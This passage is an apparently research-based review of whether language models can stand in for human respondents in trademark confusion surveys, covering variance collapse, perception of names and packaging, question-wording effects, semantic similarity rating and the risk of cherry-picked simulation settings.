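Other methods also lose variation. In the Taiwanese study, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss kept about 85% of the human spread, against 72% for the conventional method. Ku and colleagues conclude that the task itself causes part of this loss, since a best guess about a person tends towards the average. But their prompts included how common each answer was in the population, which may explain much of the models' good result. Someone forecasting a confusion survey wouldn't have those figures, because the survey is meant to measure them.

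### Matching the answers but not the people

A simulation can match the percentage of people who gave each answer to every question and still contain no one who resembles a real respondent. In October 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko measured this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured the distance from each human to the nearest simulated respondent. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for distances between humans. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

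The study tested gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite and four models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-9B, gemma-4-12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B). For comparison, it also simulated respondents with two statistical methods that use no language model. One drew each answer independently, in proportion to how often real people gave it. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between pairs of answers.

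| Source of respondents in Kumagae and Kaneko | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing every answer separately, a method that makes each simulated person's answers unrelated to one another. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since both statistical methods used the real answers and the models saw only demographics. Correcting the models' percentages on each question (last row) gave them the same information but closed only part of the gap. More reasoning, larger models and longer prompts sometimes helped, but no setting beat the copula. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 moved the ratio by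 at most 0.033. Three of the models still fell short with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans.

This matters even if a court wants only one percentage, because in an Eveready survey that percentage can depend on how each person's answers fit together. In the Winebud survey, for example, one confused answer out of three was enough to count a person as confused. Suppose that each question draws a confused answer from 10% of people. If they are the same people every time, the confusion rate is 10%. If the answers are independent, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A simulation could therefore match the human percentage on all three questions and still get the overall confusion rate badly wrong.

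### Two audits in Lithuanian

Psychologists combine answers to many questions into one score, so they have long experience of checking whether the answers fit together. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) applied psychologists' methods to a questionnaire on work and organisational change that 263 Lithuanian employees had filled in during spring 2020. The employees rated 68 statements on five- or seven-point scales. The researchers gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, profiles of 100 of these employees, with up to 11 facts about each, and had the models answer in Lithuanian.

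Each simulated sample received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the human data, including the frequency of each answer, the correlations between answers and the differences between groups. MiniMax M3 scored highest among the language models, at 0.81, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.61. A Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

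The simulated answers were too coherent. People can be diligent at their own tasks and unhelpful to colleagues, and the questionnaire has separate scales for such things. The models' answers tended to make a persona generally good or generally bad at work. By a standard test, 67% of the pairs of scales were too alike to count as separate in the simulated data, compared with 33% in the human data. The researchers also picked seven chains of influence for which the human data gave no clear evidence, and four were statistically significant in the pooled simulated data. A trademark expert who used simulated respondents to study why buyers are confused might therefore find reasons that don't apply to real buyers.

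In the second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė expanded the set to 47 text-generating models and added 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale. They used these to try both methods from the example of the 100 buyers on real data. Drawing answers at random from the probabilities matched the frequency of each answer in the human data much more closely than taking each person's most probable answer. But it weakened the correlations between answers in every model, because the draws were independent.

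The models also had trouble with reversed statements. Questionnaires word some statements in the opposite direction from the rest, such as "I usually resist new ideas", partly to catch people who agree with everything. The employees rated that statement 1.86 out of 5 on average, while Microsoft-Decision-1 rated it 3.86, as if it said the opposite. That was the most extreme case, but every model separated ordinary from reversed statements less sharply than people did.

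In eight of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than the newest model from the same line in the first audit, and in five the drop was larger than sampling noise. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the 47 models with 0.51, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 where Opus 4.7 had scored 0.79. The researchers suspect that training that rewards moderate answers caused the drops, but they didn't test this. They also ran the models with little or no reasoning. With more reasoning, three of six models tested in the first audit improved and three got worse.

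The overall scores are limited evidence because both audits rest on the same 263 people, three-quarters of them women, who answered during the first Covid lockdown. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the 100 employees alone, a second group of 100 real people averaged 0.79, while the best model reached 0.84. With samples this small, the score can't show that the best models are worse than people. The first audit has stronger evidence from a different check, in which a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly but could not do this for the copula's answers.

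### Errors in subgroups

The audits are more encouraging about groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only a persona's role, from non-manager to manager, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations. Real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46, and the models nearly always got the direction of the difference right. Changing the persona's gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference.

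However, managers' higher engagement in their work is a familiar finding, and models may do worse with groups that people write about less. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* cites a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues, who found that simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44, a group that a survey for a halal food brand would depend on.

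Accuracy also varies by topic. Ku and colleagues did not report errors by demographic group, but their models averaged 67% accuracy on which party would best improve welfare and 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Exact matches are harder on the second question because it has an 11-point scale, but the conventional method was still right 56% of the time. High accuracy on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, even in the same population.

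### When the overall rate is enough

Defenders of simulated surveys can reply that a court rarely needs to know which buyers are confused. If a model wrongly marks ten people as confused and misses ten who are, the rate is still right. Some recent models estimate overall rates well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that needs no interviews or individual training records. On new questions, the average distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt, did better, at 0.037 and 0.033.

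An estimate with an error of that size might be good enough for a rough forecast, but it would not settle a case in which the answer might be 12% or 17%. These figures also come from general surveys, and a model could do worse on a question where a minority of people are mistaken.

The reply also depends on the errors cancelling out. They do if the model misjudges individuals at random, but variance collapse pushes nearly all simulated respondents towards the same answer, and simulating more of them will not correct that. Adding more models may not help either. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed what variation there was.

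Even a correct confusion rate holds only for the mix of buyers that produced it, as with the new and experienced dentists in the Goldgate example. If 30% of new dentists and 10% of experienced dentists are confused, a model that predicts 20% for both groups gives the correct overall rate for a universe split evenly between them. If the junior firm shows that 80% of its customers are new dentists, the true rate is 26%, but the model still predicts 20%. An overall rate is therefore enough for a rough forecast when nobody disputes the make-up of the universe and the model has already matched human surveys of similar buyers and products, but in litigation that make-up is often disputed.

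## Whether models perceive names, logos and packaging as people do

Choosing the right buyers for a model to imitate doesn't help if the model can't perceive the product as they would. Courts compare two marks by how they look, how they sound and what they mean, and a close match on one can outweigh differences on the others. Squirt and Quirst, for example, are anagrams and sound alike, but only Squirt is a word.

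A shopper sees a bottle or hears its name, whereas a language model processes numbers. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It treats a picture in much the same way, cutting it into small patches that become image tokens. In most chatbots, these tokens then enter the language model together with the question. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of image tokens that Qwen2.5-7B received from 1,280 to 16, and the model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 88% to 76%. A name typed into a prompt has no lettering style, colour or sound, so the model can only draw on what it has learned about how such names look and sound.

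### Sight

Some of the best evidence in the models' favour concerns photographs of rocks. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate from 1 to 9 how similar the rocks looked in every pair of 360 photographs (64,620 pairs). They used the ratings to build a map by multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together, and then checked whether the map's axes matched qualities that people perceive. For GPT-4o the match was close for lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but weak for how red or green a rock was (0.32). The correlation for colour rose to 0.80 when the map had ten dimensions instead of eight, so GPT-4o's ratings apparently did reflect colour.

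Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would sort 120 of the photographs. In the theory they used, the similarity *s* of two rocks falls with the distance *d* between them on the map,

*s* = e^(−*c* × *d*),

where *c* is a constant estimated from people's choices. People then tend to pick the type whose known examples are, added together, most similar to the new rock. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the choices better than a map made from human similarity ratings. But most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and the models may have won mainly by being steadier.

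Models have done less well with pictures of everyday objects. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's similarity ratings with a measure built from many people's judgments of which object was the odd one out. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.61 for two sets of pictures. They rose to 0.61 and 0.65 when GPT-4o first described each picture and then rated the descriptions. Rating descriptions would be risky for packaging, because two boxes can differ by a curve or a shade that a description leaves out.

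Tests of brand recognition are closer to what a trademark case needs. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove brands from AI-generated pictures and needed a way to check whether a brand was still recognisable. They had models choose one of 12 brands, or "no brand", for each picture. The model they chose, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, matched human labels about 91% of the time. When they erased the badges from 99 pictures of BMWs, it still identified the brand as BMW every time. It had evidently learned the cars' trade dress, the legal term for a product's distinctive overall look. Many shoppers would presumably fail to recognise a few of the BMWs without badges, so the model may be better at this than people are.

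The same model also named a brand in 21% of pictures that contained none, and an older one, LLaVA-1.5-7b, did so in 47%. A simulated respondent that made this error would report confusion over plain packaging. The test also could not record partial resemblance, though trademark disputes are mostly about products that partly resemble another brand's. A grille that reminds people slightly of BMW had to count as either BMW or something else.

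Models also misread pictures that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 simple questions, more than half of them with images. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% came from errors of visual perception, most often about a position or direction (31% of all wrong answers) or a count (23%). When people tried a larger set of candidate questions, they did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. This matters for packaging because the brand name is text in an image.

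The 73% is a share of mistakes, and the best models made few. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that some model had already failed. They used another model to classify the errors, though a second classifying model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. On a different benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed only 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts at visual reasoning to visual perception.

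Different models often make the same mistakes. On tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. On 16% of the 2,876 items in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed in all three runs; GPT-6 Astra was added later. An expert who checks a simulated survey by repeating it with a second model may therefore reproduce a visual error instead of finding it.

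Models can also notice details that people miss. In the main online experiment by Kang and colleagues, 100 people and 20 models answered questions about the same pictures. People were right 67% of the time when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 93.5% of the time. Some of the questions that people missed and models got right concerned small details in large pictures. On one such question, 13 of 14 chatbot-style models answered correctly, but no more than two in five people did under any condition. A model shown a photograph of a package might likewise read the true manufacturer's name in small print that most shoppers would never notice.

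Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under limited viewing conditions, such as an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed 9% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, but the new answers were no closer to those of people who had actually viewed under those conditions. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between viewing conditions, compared with 14 for people. Telling a simulated respondent that it is a hurried shopper may likewise fail to make it answer like one.

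### Sound

Squirt's survey in Chicago used only radio advertisements, so a model standing in for those respondents would need to know how the two names sound. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could learn such things from text. The researchers gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of written descriptions of things that people had seen, heard or tasted, such as the numerical codes for two colours, and asked how similar the two things were. Every prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human data.

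| Kind of perception | Highest correlation with people in Marjieh and colleagues | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4's result for consonants is better than it looks, because it is about as high as the agreement among human listeners allowed. People had listened to recordings of 16 consonants, and when the researchers split these listeners into two halves, the halves had a correlation of only 0.46 with each other. GPT-4 heard no recordings, and it can't have memorised the ratings, because the researchers had collected them themselves and not yet published them. When they asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it referred to where in the mouth a speaker forms each sound, which is standard in phonetics textbooks.

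A brand name is harder for a model to judge than a single consonant because its sound also depends on vowels, stress and rhythm. With an invented name like Quirst, the model also has to predict how strangers would pronounce it. Shoppers may hear the name over a bad speaker or from someone with a different accent. The consonant ratings suggest that a model could detect that "Goldgate" and "Colgate" begin with closely related sounds, but it is unclear whether it would weigh that similarity against the extra "d" as a listener does. Some newer models accept audio, so a researcher could at least test them on audio of the advertisements.

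### Meaning

Models that learn mostly from text should do best on meaning, and the word ratings in the study by Ogg and colleagues support this. Eight people had rated how related each pair of 67 everyday objects was. GPT-4o's average ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the human average, higher than for pictures. Two people's ratings typically had a correlation of only about 0.50, so GPT-4o predicted the group's average better than one person predicted another, partly because averaging removes the quirks of single raters.

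The simulation lacked those quirks. Ogg and colleagues created 24 simulated participants by giving each one a name, such as "Ms. Olson" or "Dr. Kim". The GPT-4o participants agreed with one another far more than the people did. Some other models varied about as much as people but matched the human average less well. Without the names, GPT-4o came slightly closer to that average, at 0.76. The study had only eight human participants, so it is weak evidence of how the public varies, but the pattern is the same variance collapse that appears in opinion surveys.

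GPT-4o also did better on pairs from the same broad category (0.78), such as two animals, than on pairs from different categories (0.60). The better models tended to rate dissimilar things as almost unrelated, while people saw some connections. Trademark disputes can depend on such connections, as when a motel chain uses part of a hamburger restaurant's name.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a similar result for the senses that people associate with words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave ratings close to people's, but their ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other.

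Marketing researchers draw perceptual maps, which place brands close together when buyers see them as similar. In one comparison of 21 car brands, people and GPT-4 both rated how similar each pair was. The researchers then took the brands in threes and checked, for example, whether BMW was rated more similar to Audi than to Ford. GPT-4 and the people agreed on 81.5% of these comparisons. Chance agreement would be 50%, and two random resamplings of the human data agreed on about 90%, so GPT-4 came fairly close to the highest agreement that could be expected.

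The same researchers had an older model, GPT-Neo, complete sentences such as "The car brand BMW is similar to the car brand". A well-known brand such as Ford can come up often after any prompt, whether or not it resembles the brand in question, so they used a method designed to correct for fame. With that method, the model's results matched the human ratings on 72% of the comparisons. An Eveready survey also asks for a name without offering any, so a model answering one could name the market leader because of its fame.

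These results are encouraging for famous brands, which people often compare in reviews and on forums. People write much less about a regional grapefruit soda, so models are probably worse at predicting what buyers associate with it.

### Reactions to a design

A confusion survey also asks respondents to judge what they have seen. In design research, models have predicted such judgments poorly. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 tests that organisations had run on the research platform UXtweak. The tests had 2,073 participants and covered 78 separate choices between designs such as app screens, illustrations and pieces of text. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same designs.

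The best results came from describing the whole audience to the model and having it produce the answers of 20 people at a time. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched people's most popular choice of design in 53% of the choices, and its distribution of votes differed significantly from the human one in 44%. GPT-5.2 did somewhat better, at 65% and 38%, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The usual method of simulating one person per call did much worse, giving the wrong distribution in 91% of the choices, because nearly all the simulated people preferred the same design. Adding details about age, education and personality to the audience description made no clear difference.

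All three researchers have ties to UXtweak, which earns its money from research with real users and would lose business if simulation worked. But the tests averaged only about 71 people each, so some real differences probably went undetected, which would make the models look better than they are.

The models' reasons were also unconvincing. Some cited how visible the buttons were, though the buttons were identical in every option. The models never complained about unfamiliar words, as people did. Unconvincing reasons would be a particular problem in an Eveready survey, where lawyers rely on respondents' reasons to show that the mark caused the confusion. A simulated respondent might give a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how it, or anyone else, reached the answer.

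In *The AI Eye*, Tsai and Lai used ChatGPT and Claude to try to reproduce four published findings about how people respond to advertisements and logos. The models reproduced two of the findings, showed no effect for a third, and showed the opposite effect for the fourth. ChatGPT and Claude also sometimes disagreed. Four findings are too few to estimate a success rate, but a company that tested a new logo this way could not tell whether the models had matched people's responses, missed an effect, or reversed it.

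### A measure that asks no questions

Courts have trouble judging whether a survey's wording has pushed people towards an answer. In *From scanner to court*, Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to measure similarity without any wording. Their method relies on repetition suppression, which means that brain cells tend to respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. The response to a package is weaker when a person has just seen a similar one than when they have just seen a very different one.

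They scanned 26 people who watched a stream of product pictures without knowing the purpose of the study. In the important trials, a competing product appeared just before Reese's Peanut Butter Cups or the laundry product OxiClean. The researchers measured the drop in activity in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain that responds to objects, and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* is the drop after a given competitor, the index is

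(*R* − *R*min) / (*R*same − *R*min),

where *R*same is the drop when the famous product follows itself and *R*min is the smallest drop after any competitor.

Separately, Zhang and colleagues gave online respondents three surveys about how similar the products looked. One was meant to be neutral. Another favoured the trademark owner and called infringing products "copycats", and the third favoured the accused company and called firms that sue "trademark bullies". The surveys also differed in less obvious ways, such as the response scale. Only the neutral survey's results agreed well with the brain data.

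| Survey in Zhang and colleagues | Correlation with the neural index, sweets | Correlation with the neural index, cleaning products |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Favouring the trademark owner | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Favouring the accused company | 0.17 | 0.09 |

When the researchers repeated the exercise without the most blatant wording, the neutral survey still fitted the index best, though by a smaller margin in one comparison. The demonstration was easier than a real case because they had created the bias and knew which survey was supposed to be neutral. They also used a small set of products, and the participants they scanned were 22 years old on average.

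A language model could offer a much cheaper version of the same check. Researchers can compare the numbers a model converts two pictures into, which avoids the bias that a question's wording can introduce. Sanders and colleagues did this for the rocks with several image-only systems, but the results matched human similarity judgments less well than the ratings chatbots gave when asked. For packaging, researchers would first have to show that the differences between these numbers track what shoppers see, as Zhang and colleagues did for the brain index.

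### Why similarity is not confusion

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect measure of similarity would not settle the legal question. Their index cannot distinguish lookalikes made by the same company from those made by a different one. Two of the "competitors" they included for their close resemblance to the originals, Reese's Sticks and a foreign version of OxiClean, come from the same manufacturers as the originals, so a shopper who assumes a shared source is correct. Toffee Crisp, a British sweet, comes from a different company than Reese's, and a court found its packaging confusingly similar to that of Reese's.

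Similarity and confusion are much closer in perception research than in trademark law. For loudness and taste, Marjieh and colleagues used older data in which similarity was calculated from how often people mistook one tone or flavour for another. Confusion there means failing to tell two things apart. In trademark law, a buyer who easily tells Squirt from Quirst is still confused if they think one company makes both.

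Several things affect whether buyers who notice that two products look alike conclude that the same company makes them. A buyer who has never heard of Colgate can't think it makes Goldgate, however alike the boxes look. A buyer who knows that supermarkets sell their own imitations of famous brands may notice the resemblance at once and conclude that Goldgate is one of them. Price matters too, since people examine a suitcase more carefully than a chocolate bar, and a suspiciously low price can reveal an imitation. It also matters whether the two products are sold on the same shelf or apart. Buyers vary in how much attention they pay, and those in a hurry may remember the older mark badly.

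The theory that Sanders and colleagues used for rocks can show how much this matters. Suppose a shopper decides who makes Goldgate by comparing it with the toothpastes she knows. Its similarity to Colgate is 0.6, and its similarity to each of two other brands is 0.2. She also gives some weight, *w*, to the possibility that it comes from a company she has never heard of. Her chance of naming Colgate is then

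0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + *w*).

If she rarely sees new brands and *w* is 0.2, the chance is 50%. If she shops where unfamiliar brands are common and *w* is 2, the chance is 20%. These numbers are invented. The chance changes only because her experience of the market does, since the packages and their similarity are the same in both cases.

The people who sorted the rocks had learned the ten types beforehand, and the researchers estimated the constant *c* from the sorters' choices. Shoppers aren't taught which company makes which product, so to turn a model's similarity ratings into a confusion rate, an expert would need to know which brands buyers recognize and how readily they assume that two brands are connected. Finding this out requires a survey of buyers, unless a model can supply those facts too.

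Similarity predicts much of what judges decide, which is why Zhang and colleagues concentrated on it. A company choosing among 200 possible names could reasonably use a model's ratings to discard the ones closest to existing marks. The ranking only needs to be roughly right for this, and the company can still survey people about the few names that remain.

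## How wording and answer format change the result

Even if a model perceived packaging exactly as shoppers do, its answers could still depend on how the question is asked. Small changes to a question can alter the results of both human and simulated surveys, though not always in the same direction.

### Leading questions, lists and guesses

In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1981, Vidal Sassoon objected to a commercial for a rival's shampoo. According to the commercial, the shampoo had scored higher than other brands in tests with more than 900 women. Each woman had rated only one shampoo, but viewers might have thought that each had compared several. In its survey, Vidal Sassoon asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried and offered the answers one, two, three, four, and five or more.

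Diamond and colleagues point out that the word "different" and four of the five answer choices suggest more than one brand. A neutral question would have asked how many brands each woman tried, without listing answers. In the survey, 95% of those who answered chose two or more. Nobody asked viewers the neutral question, so we can't tell how much of that result came from the commercial and how much from the question.

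Giving people a list of answers can change their responses even when the list isn't slanted. In one survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, 62% of people picked "to think for themselves" from five options as the most important thing for children to learn, but only 5% gave that answer without a list. People have to come up with a company's name themselves in an Eveready survey, while they choose from given answers in a Squirt survey, so we should expect the two formats to give somewhat different results even for the same pair of marks.

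The order of the options matters too. People who read a list tend to favour the first option, and people who hear one tend to favour the last. These effects are usually small, and researchers rotate the order to offset them. In one dispute over jackets, a Kansas court gave a survey less weight because the expert had always shown the jackets in the same order.

People also guess when "don't know" isn't offered as an answer. Offering it typically raises the proportion who choose it by 20–25%. This usually has little effect on how the remaining answers divide, but a confusion rate is a share of all respondents, so it falls when guessers choose "don't know" instead. A stricter method is to ask first whether respondents have an opinion, but this can discourage people who do have one from giving it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, has also inflated agreement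 by about 10% across a number of studies.

### The same changes with models

In a Squirt survey that asked "Are these from the same company?", acquiescence (the tendency to say yes) would increase the number of people counted as confused, but language models may lean towards no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models (GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral Small and Gemma 2) questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition. On the English questions, GPT-4o rejected the statement 37% of the time when it chose between two neutral options, and 63% of the time when it had to say yes or no. The other four models also rejected the statement more often when they had to say yes or no. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

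In Braun's counts, all five models rejected the underlying statement more often under every yes-or-no wording than with neutral options. This suggests a different explanation from Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no", even when asked whether they disagree. With neutral options, Gemma accepted the statement 2,985 times out of 3,394. If wording had no effect, it would also have answered "no" about 2,985 times when asked whether it disagreed, but it did so only 1,605 times.

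These results show that a wording that inflates confusion among people might hide it among simulated respondents. They don't show how large the effect would be in a confusion survey, because the questions had right answers and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. An earlier study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), tested five kinds of bias and found no model that followed the human pattern on all of them. Every model also gave different answers after changes to the questions that don't affect people's answers.

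Answer order can affect models much more than people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Phi-3-mini is very small, and larger models may do better. Researchers generally handle this as they do with people, by running scales in both directions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that did so for every scale.

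Rotation works well for people because most of them have an opinion, and the order changes their answers only slightly. A model's answers may reflect little besides the order. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work in which correcting for order and labels moved models' answers towards an even split between the options. A simulated respondent that always chose the first option in a Squirt survey would, after rotation, produce a confusion rate of 50%, which would look like strong evidence of infringement even though the answers did not depend on the products.

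The researcher must also decide what counts as the model's answer. Researchers can take the option with the highest probability as the first word of the reply, or they can let the model write freely and then interpret the text. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that these two methods often disagree, so two researchers could ask the same model the same question and report different results.

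### Semantic similarity rating

When models have to give a rating as a number, they tend to favor the middle of the scale and avoid the ends. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their 37 models chose the midpoint of a scale 17 percentage points more often than people did, and the two ends 22 points less often. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that asking for a number causes the problem. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, has four steps.

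1. The model receives a persona prompt and a picture of a product idea. It says in a sentence or two how likely it is to buy the product.
2. An embedding model, which is a separate program, turns the reply into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The researchers have written five reference statements, running from "unlikely to buy" (1) to "likely to buy" (5), and the program turns these into vectors too. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the reply *a* and each statement *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The closer this is to 1, the closer the two directions are.
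4. The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by the total. This gives a probability for each point on the scale.

Suppose a simulated shopper writes, "I'd probably try it, the price seems fair." With invented similarities, the calculation might go like this.

| Point on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reply | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
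| After subtracting the lowest | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 0% | 7% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The average rating is 4.0. Without the subtraction, every point on the rating scale would get between 18% and 22%, because even opposite statements about buying something have fairly similar vectors. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

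They tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, answered by 9,300 Americans. The table below gives two measures. The first is how well the simulated averages tracked the human averages across products, as a percentage of the human ceiling (how well one half of the human respondents predicts the other). The second is how closely the spread of simulated ratings matched the spread of human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. In the "second call" method, the same model read the written reply and converted it to a number.

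| Method in Maier and colleagues | GPT-4o: share of ceiling | GPT-4o: match in spread | Gemini 2.0 Flash: share of ceiling | Gemini 2.0 Flash: match in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Written reply, second call | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The models used more information than the general type of product. A conventional machine-learning method, trained on half of the surveys using details about the respondents and products, reached only 65% of the ceiling on the other half.

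Semantic similarity rating improves on asking for a number much more clearly in the spread of ratings than in the ranking of products. When GPT-4o read a text description instead of seeing the picture, asking for a number reached 90% of the ceiling and semantic similarity rating only 83%. The formula also creates some of the spread, which makes the good match in spread less impressive. Even if every simulated shopper had written the same sentence, the panel would still have shown the mixture of ratings in the example, so the method can hide variance collapse without fixing it.

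In another of the paper's experiments, Maier and colleagues left all demographic details out of Gemini's prompts. The match in spread rose to 0.91, but the share of the ceiling fell from 92% to 50%, using the best set of reference statements each time. People's average ratings were close to 4 for nearly every product, so a model that gave every product a mildly positive rating could match that pattern without distinguishing good ideas from bad ones.

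All the authors work for the consulting firm PyMC Labs or for Colgate-Palmolive, and both companies could benefit if simulated customers became widely accepted. The authors also adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the statements would work elsewhere. A separate test, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), suggests that the wording of such statements matters a great deal. Over 69 test cases, semantic similarity rating found the exact rating 65–77% of the time, and using natural instead of formal language in the reference statements changed accuracy by 29 percentage points. Claude and GPT-4o were more accurate when they rated the text themselves (87% and 83%), but their ratings varied far less.

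Purchase intent also differs from confusion because a shopper can't be wrong about wanting a body wash. Respondents to an Eveready survey name a company, so there is no scale to convert their answers to. A Squirt survey could use a scale from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies", but even a firm answer of "different companies" would probably be similar enough to some of the "same company" statements for the formula to give them a little probability. Added up over a whole panel, these small probabilities could produce a confusion rate even if no simulated respondent had been confused.

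### Choosing the settings that give the best answer

Maier and colleagues could use human data to see which version worked, but an expert with a new trademark case and no human survey would have to choose without it. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much such choices matter. The first test used two questionnaires that 85 people had completed, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. People's scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26.

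Cummins simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and question format. The nine models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3. Every choice was defensible, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. When only GPT-3.5's temperature changed, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

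The human correlation is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them randomly into halves, the two halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' correlations typically differed from a half's by only slightly more, 0.26. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. With so many simulations to choose from, one will nearly always fit, so a good fit found afterwards is weak evidence.

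Cummins's second test used more people, with 500 respondents and 66 combinations of settings. It repeated part of the work by Argyle and colleagues on political surveys to see how well models reproduced the links between people's characteristics, attitudes and votes. Among the 53 combinations that gave usable results, correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study. The best combination used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full information about each person, but similar settings had ranked in the bottom third in the first test. Success on one task was therefore a poor guide to which settings would work on another.

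Litigants already choose survey designs that favour them, and cheap simulations would give them far more designs to choose from. Suppose the true confusion rate is 15%, and estimates from 66 defensible simulation settings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest estimate would average about 29% and the lowest about 1%. The plaintiff's expert could report the highest and the defendant's expert the lowest, and both could defend their settings.

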